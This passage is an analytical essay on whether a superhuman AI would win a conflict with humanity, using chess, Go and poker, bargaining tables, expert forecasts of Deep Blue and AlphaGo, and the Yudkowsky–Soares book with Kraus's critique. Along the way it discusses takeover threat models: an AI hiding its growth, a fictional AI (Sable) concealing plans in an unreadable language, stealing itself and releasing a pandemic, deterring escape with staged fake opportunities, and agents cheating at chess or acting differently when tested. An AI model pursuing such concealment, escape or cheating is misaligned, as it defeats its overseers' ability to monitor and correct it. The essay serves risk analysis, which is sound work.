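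People would have a kind of access to the AI that no poker player has to an opponent. The company that built it could practice against copies of it, as researchers did with KataGo, record everything it wrote, and examine its internal settings. But the company could have all the numbers inside the network without understanding them.

A copy also reveals less if the AI makes some choices at random. You could know that a poker player bluffs one time in three in a certain situation and still not know whether they are bluffing now. Brown and Sandholm aimed for a strategy that would do well even against the opponent best able to exploit it. Copies would therefore be most useful against an AI that acted predictably, or for finding a flaw it didn't know it had.

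People could also use tests to keep the AI uncertain. Suppose they staged 99 fake chances to escape for every real one, and the AI couldn't tell them apart. If it took the first chance it saw, people would catch it 99% of the time. An AI that understood this might never try, however clever it was. But the method works only while the fakes are convincing, and a superhuman AI would be hard to fool.

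The most valuable information the AI could hide might be that a conflict had begun. Stratego players know from the start that they are opponents, but people might not know that an AI had become their opponent, and being able to inspect it would not help them if nobody thought to do so.

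## Whether there is a clear win and a record to judge by

Chess players know when the game has started, what their opponent wants and what counts as winning. The game is zero-sum, so a much weaker player will almost certainly end up worse off, and people can check this against an enormous number of finished games. A conflict with a superhuman AI might have no agreed win condition, and there is no record of earlier conflicts with one.

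### When both sides lose by fighting

Suppose an AI and humanity both want something worth 100 points, and the AI would win a fight over it 90% of the time. The table shows what each side can expect on average, first if fighting does no damage and then if it destroys 20 of the 100 points, whoever wins.

| Choice | AI, harmless fight | Humanity, harmless fight | AI, costly fight | Humanity, costly fight |
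|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 90 | 10 | 72 | 8 |
| Split 80–20 without fighting | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The harmless fight is zero-sum, like chess. The AI expects 90 points from fighting, so it turns down 80, and any offer it would accept leaves humanity no better off than a fight would. In the version where fighting does damage, any split that gives the AI between 72 and 92 points, including the offer of 80, leaves both sides better off than a fight would. The AI would still be very likely to win a fight, as line 6 of the argument claims, but the fight might never happen.

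Strength still affects the terms of a settlement. If the AI were certain to win, humanity would get nothing by fighting and would do better to accept even one point out of 100. The AI would also have little reason to offer more if winning destroyed little, so if a certain victory destroyed only one point, the AI would never gain by leaving humanity more than one.

A deal also has to last. Suppose that the AI's chance of winning is 50% today but will be 99% in a few years. With the same 20 points of damage, humanity can expect 40 points from a fight today and only 0.8 from a later one. People who can't make the AI keep its promises then have a reason to fight now, and the AI has a reason to hide how fast it is growing. Bargaining is therefore most promising early on, provided that people can enforce the terms.

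The table assumes, perhaps wrongly, that both sides want the same thing. An AI that wanted to run one long calculation on a few data centers could finish it while everyone else carried on as before, so even if we knew it would reach its goal, we would not know whether we would lose. The two sides might also define winning differently. If people mainly want to survive and the AI mainly wants to avoid being switched off, a lasting standoff would satisfy both.

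Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be much less convenient. They point out that evolution favored humans who survived and reproduced, yet people ended up craving ice cream. They argue that companies could likewise train an AI to be helpful and get one with strange goals that leave little use for people. Kraus, who reviewed their book for Lawfare, replies that evolution had no engineers to pause it, run test cases and make changes. AI developers do have that advantage, but they can correct only the faults they find.

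### Whether a chess engine wants to win

Some critics deny that engines have goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, uses chess as an example in "The Problem", an introduction to the dangers of AI. A reply called *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that a chess bot isn't "trying to win" in any ordinary sense. After training, it receives no reward for winning. It doesn't know that the positions it sees belong to the same game, and it doesn't object to illegal moves or look for more games to win.

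The critic adds that chess bots don't bait weaker opponents into mistakes. This is true of ordinary engines, but the Leela engines for handicap games do bait them.

The critic's main argument is that training a bot to win at chess gives us little reason to expect it to try to win in the real world. "Trying to win" describes the bot's choices among legal chess moves very well, but many goals would produce the same moves, and only a few of them would also look like trying to win in the real world. Training doesn't favor those few, because it never rewards any action outside the game.

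A MIRI employee who had worked on "The Problem" replied that, as far as they knew, nobody at MIRI thought a chess bot would become dangerous with enough training. The employee said chess programs pursue a goal but are safe because they can do so little. They argued that you could list every move a chess program might output and check that none of them kills anyone, which is impossible for a general AI. They said the example was meant only to answer people who say that AI will never outperform humans at thinking or stick to one aim over many steps. As another commenter phrased the claim, a superhuman AI would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among legal moves.

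The critic complained that "The Problem" uses the word "goal" some 80 times without defining it. Having a goal could mean that a simple description predicts what a system does everywhere. A chess bot has no goal in this sense, since it ignores many real-world actions that would help it win. Or having a goal could mean only that the system moves toward something more often than away from it. Almost any useful AI has goals in this sense, but we can't conclude much about its long-run behavior from that.

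This distinction matters for line 6 because an AI that was goal-directed only in the weaker sense might abandon a conflict halfway through, or never start one. The chess example can't show which sense will apply to a superhuman AI, and the MIRI employee more or less concedes this by describing the example as an existence proof.

The cheating experiments with language models provide some newer evidence. Agents told to beat a chess program often went outside the game for help instead of relying on legal moves, but changing one sentence of the instructions made GPT-6 Astra far less likely to do so. A fixed desire to win at chess would be unlikely to disappear so easily. The agents seem to have been pursuing their idea of what the user wanted, which can still be dangerous when that idea is wrong.

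### Different goals and the same resources

Defenders reply that the exact goal may not matter, because many different goals would lead an AI to compete with people for the same resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in a paper on "basic AI drives". *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, summarizes it with a computer whose goal is to win at chess. The computer would have reason to acquire anything that improved its chances, such as more resources, and would threaten anything in its way, including people. The post rejects this as a fantasy, which it plainly is for existing chess engines. But Omohundro's argument applies only to an AI that can think of such actions and carry them out.

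The usual example of such an AI is one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, expects it to finish its research and take control of all the matter nearby before it makes any. People might face the same early moves from an AI with a completely different goal, such as calculating digits of pi or building telescopes.

The argument is strongest for goals that an AI can always satisfy further. An AI that wanted a thousand paperclips would need very little, although it might still want to guard them. Even an AI with unlimited wants might lose little by tolerating people, because the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light and such an AI might be able to collect the rest. But it would need some reason to give up even that small share. And before it could reach the rest of the solar system, it would have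 to share the Earth's power stations and factories with people who could switch it off or build a rival.

Competition for resources doesn't make a conflict zero-sum either. Countries compete for oil and also trade it, partly because wars are expensive. So the defenders' answer gives a good reason to expect interests to clash, but whether that leads to a fight depends on what the AI would lose by fighting and whether people have anything it needs.

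### What experts expected from Deep Blue

We trust Stockfish because of its results under the same rules that will apply to the next game. Even people who have never played it can know how strong it is. According to the release notes for Stockfish 17, one public database covers more than 45 billion chess positions. Before engines could beat the best players, people had to guess, and their guesses show how well people forecast without a record of results.

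Early forecasts overestimated the machines. In 1968 the AI pioneer John McCarthy bet the Scottish chess player David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 with a 4.5–1.5 victory over the program Chess 4.7. He then offered a prize for the first program to beat him, and nobody collected it until 1989.

In 1996, before Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, Levy said that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and added, "I'd stake my life on it." Deep Blue won the first game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. He afterward wrote in TIME that the inflexibility of the program's intelligence "makes me think I have a few years left."

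Kasparov and Deep Blue played their rematch 15 months later, in May 1997. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, in effect repeating the result of the first match. US Chess also reported that experts favored him, and Lake (1997), writing for the University of Alberta, had predicted a 4–2 win. When Kasparov won the first game, many spectators and experts started talking about a rout. He then lost the second and sixth games, drew the other three and lost the match 3.5–2.5.

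The old record was a poor guide because Deep Blue had changed. It was now twice as fast, and its team had hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve the program's knowledge of chess. Schaeffer and Plaat write that Kasparov refused to believe it could be much better than commercial programs. He planned to play slowly and wait for the mistakes computers usually made. By his own account, the plan worked perfectly in the first game but in none of the later ones.

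Even after the match, it wasn't clear whether Kasparov or Deep Blue was better. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and in the sixth he fell into a well-known opening trap on move seven. Only three games had a winner. If Kasparov had been a two-to-one favorite in each of them, Deep Blue would still have won at least two about 26% of the time.

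People who looked at the long trend made better predictions than those who looked at the last match. On the day the rematch began, The Independent's *Go for its plug, Garry* (1997) also called Kasparov the clear favorite, but calculated from growth in processing speed that he had no more than a couple of years left. In The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Chess Master Beats Computer*, an article about the 1996 match, the computer chess pioneer Tony Marsland gave the best humans another five or ten years.

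The same approach failed in Go. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year, and projected that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. A program did so two years later, because DeepMind had found a much better method.

### What experts expected from AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016 and said AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March.

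| Forecaster | Forecast for the match against Lee Sedol |
|---|---|
| Lee Sedol, in February | A win for himself, 5–0 or 4–1 |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, checkers researcher | "I would put my money on the human" |
| Hajin Lee, International Go Federation | 50% for AlphaGo |
| One user of a public forecasting site | 5% for AlphaGo |
| All forecasters on that site, the day before | 65% for AlphaGo |
| Metaculus, the day before | 64% for AlphaGo |

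Lee Sedol had studied AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and thought the program was still slightly weaker than he was. He also thought it had not had enough time to improve, though he expected the result to be hard to guess in a year or two (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). On the eve of the match, he said he might not win 5–0 after all, since he could lose a game through a human mistake (Yoon, 2016, *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.*). Other top professionals had also expected an overwhelming human victory, according to a University of British Columbia memo by Lynn.

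Schaeffer had seen experts underestimate Deep Blue, but he made a similar mistake with AlphaGo. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he compared it to a child prodigy that lacked experience, though he thought it could reach the top within a year or two. The forecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance also relied on Fan Hui's games, and reasoned that Lee Sedol was a much stronger player. In a comment on Good Judgment Open, the forecaster ranked this forecast among the five most confident of about 50.

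AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 (Fortune, 2016). Like Kasparov, Lee had judged his opponent by an earlier version, which DeepMind then had five more months to improve.

The crowd did better than the experts. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew forecasts from 571 people. Most of them surely knew less about Go than Lee Sedol, but they may have given more weight to how quickly AlphaGo was improving. A few results can also tell people a lot if they are willing to change their minds. On the different question of whether a program would beat a professional at all, the Metaculus forecast rose from 30% to 90% after the Fan Hui match, according to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

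Clear wins and records can also lead people to conclude too much. When AlphaGo was 2–0 up and winning the third game, Yudkowsky wrote that Lee Sedol was probably "far outclassed by a superhuman player" and that AlphaGo might win even if it gave him a one-stone handicap. He laughed at the idea that professionals could spot its mistakes. Lee Sedol then won the fourth game, after AlphaGo played some moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky added a note that partly withdrew his analysis and called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs". He admitted that people might sometimes be able to beat a partly superhuman program for longer than he had thought.

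In the longer run, he was right about Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017 and that a later version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. Those matches helped build a record that made the answer clear. But KataGo's trouble with loops later showed that a superhuman program could have bugs for years without anyone knowing how to exploit them.

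These famous matches are a biased sample of forecasts, because people remember surprises. But they show that forecasts can be wrong in either direction and that even the best players may be poor judges of a new kind of opponent. This gives critics less reason to be confident that people in a conflict with AI would notice in time that they were outmatched. It also gives defenders less reason to be confident in their own forecasts, since no such conflict has ever happened.

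### Cavalry, Normans and the Gulf War

Humanity has never fought a superhuman AI, so defenders of the model use examples from history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. We know the regiment would lose because a long record of using machine guns and aircraft shows what they do to soldiers on horseback. An AI has no such arsenal yet, so the example helps people imagine a hopeless fight but doesn't show that a fight with AI would be hopeless.

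Yudkowsky and Soares's direct reasons for confidence, such as an AI's speed and ability to copy itself, are stronger than the cavalry example because they concern AI itself. Computer chips switch so much faster than neurons that an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person.

Kraus accepts that such advantages could greatly speed up research, but argues that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI called Sable hides its plans by thinking in a language its makers can't read, steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic using biology labs. Kraus points out that people could do better at each stage by treating the unreadable language as a warning, guarding the AI's files and securing the labs. These precautions would also hinder many other plans.

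Other writers use real wars as models. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a superhuman AI to the Normans, who conquered England in 1066 with a few thousand troops against an army from a much larger kingdom. Better tactics, castles and organization let them keep control with so small a force. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, uses the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition crushed Iraq's army. It claims that a lead of one to three years in superhuman AI could give a country an equally decisive advantage, so it describes one group of people defeating another with AI's help.

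These cases show that a smaller or better-equipped side can win quickly, and that the larger side doesn't always win. But they are all victories. A critic could cite Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better weapons and still failed to achieve its aims. To estimate the odds from history, you would need to count both victories and failures, then decide which of them resemble a conflict with AI.

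The same military result can also mean very different things for the losers, depending on what the winners want. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left the Iraqi government in power. The Normans took over England but needed its people to work the land. An AI might not need anyone's labor once it had robots.

Kraus thinks the book relies too much on comparisons in general. The book admits that some of them make AI look easier to control, then lists ways in which superhuman AI would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus notes that this is another comparison, and that one could answer it by comparing their origins, since nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already deadly, whereas today's AI developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

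### Learning from weaker AIs

Weaker AIs might provide the nearest thing to a record. People can study how current systems behave, improve their safety methods and do the same with each new generation. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would work, because an AI that is safe to test is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone. They compare this approach to testing a spacecraft on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus replies that they never make clear why there should be such a sharp divide between the two situations.

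Kasparov's experience supports a more modest worry, because his knowledge of the 1996 machine misled him after a single upgrade, even though chess computers still worked in much the same way. But he had little chance to study the new version before the match, and its makers had good reason to keep it secret. The developers of an AI can study each version before they release it. This makes frequent small upgrades much safer than occasional large ones, as long as the AI doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

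The book imagines that Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In November 2026 people proved it with the help of AI, and no takeover has followed. This is slight evidence that AI can be brilliant at mathematics without being able or inclined to seize power, but only a few weeks have passed, and Sable can do more than prove theorems.

A record this short can't justify very high confidence. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Results alone could support a similar figure for the narrower claim that a superhuman AI would win a conflict, but you would need to see it win 598 conflicts in a row to be 95% confident that its chance of winning was at least 99.5%. Stockfish could win that many games against ordinary players in an afternoon. Humanity might not survive its first loss, so defenders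 of the claim have to rely on arguments about what an AI could do.
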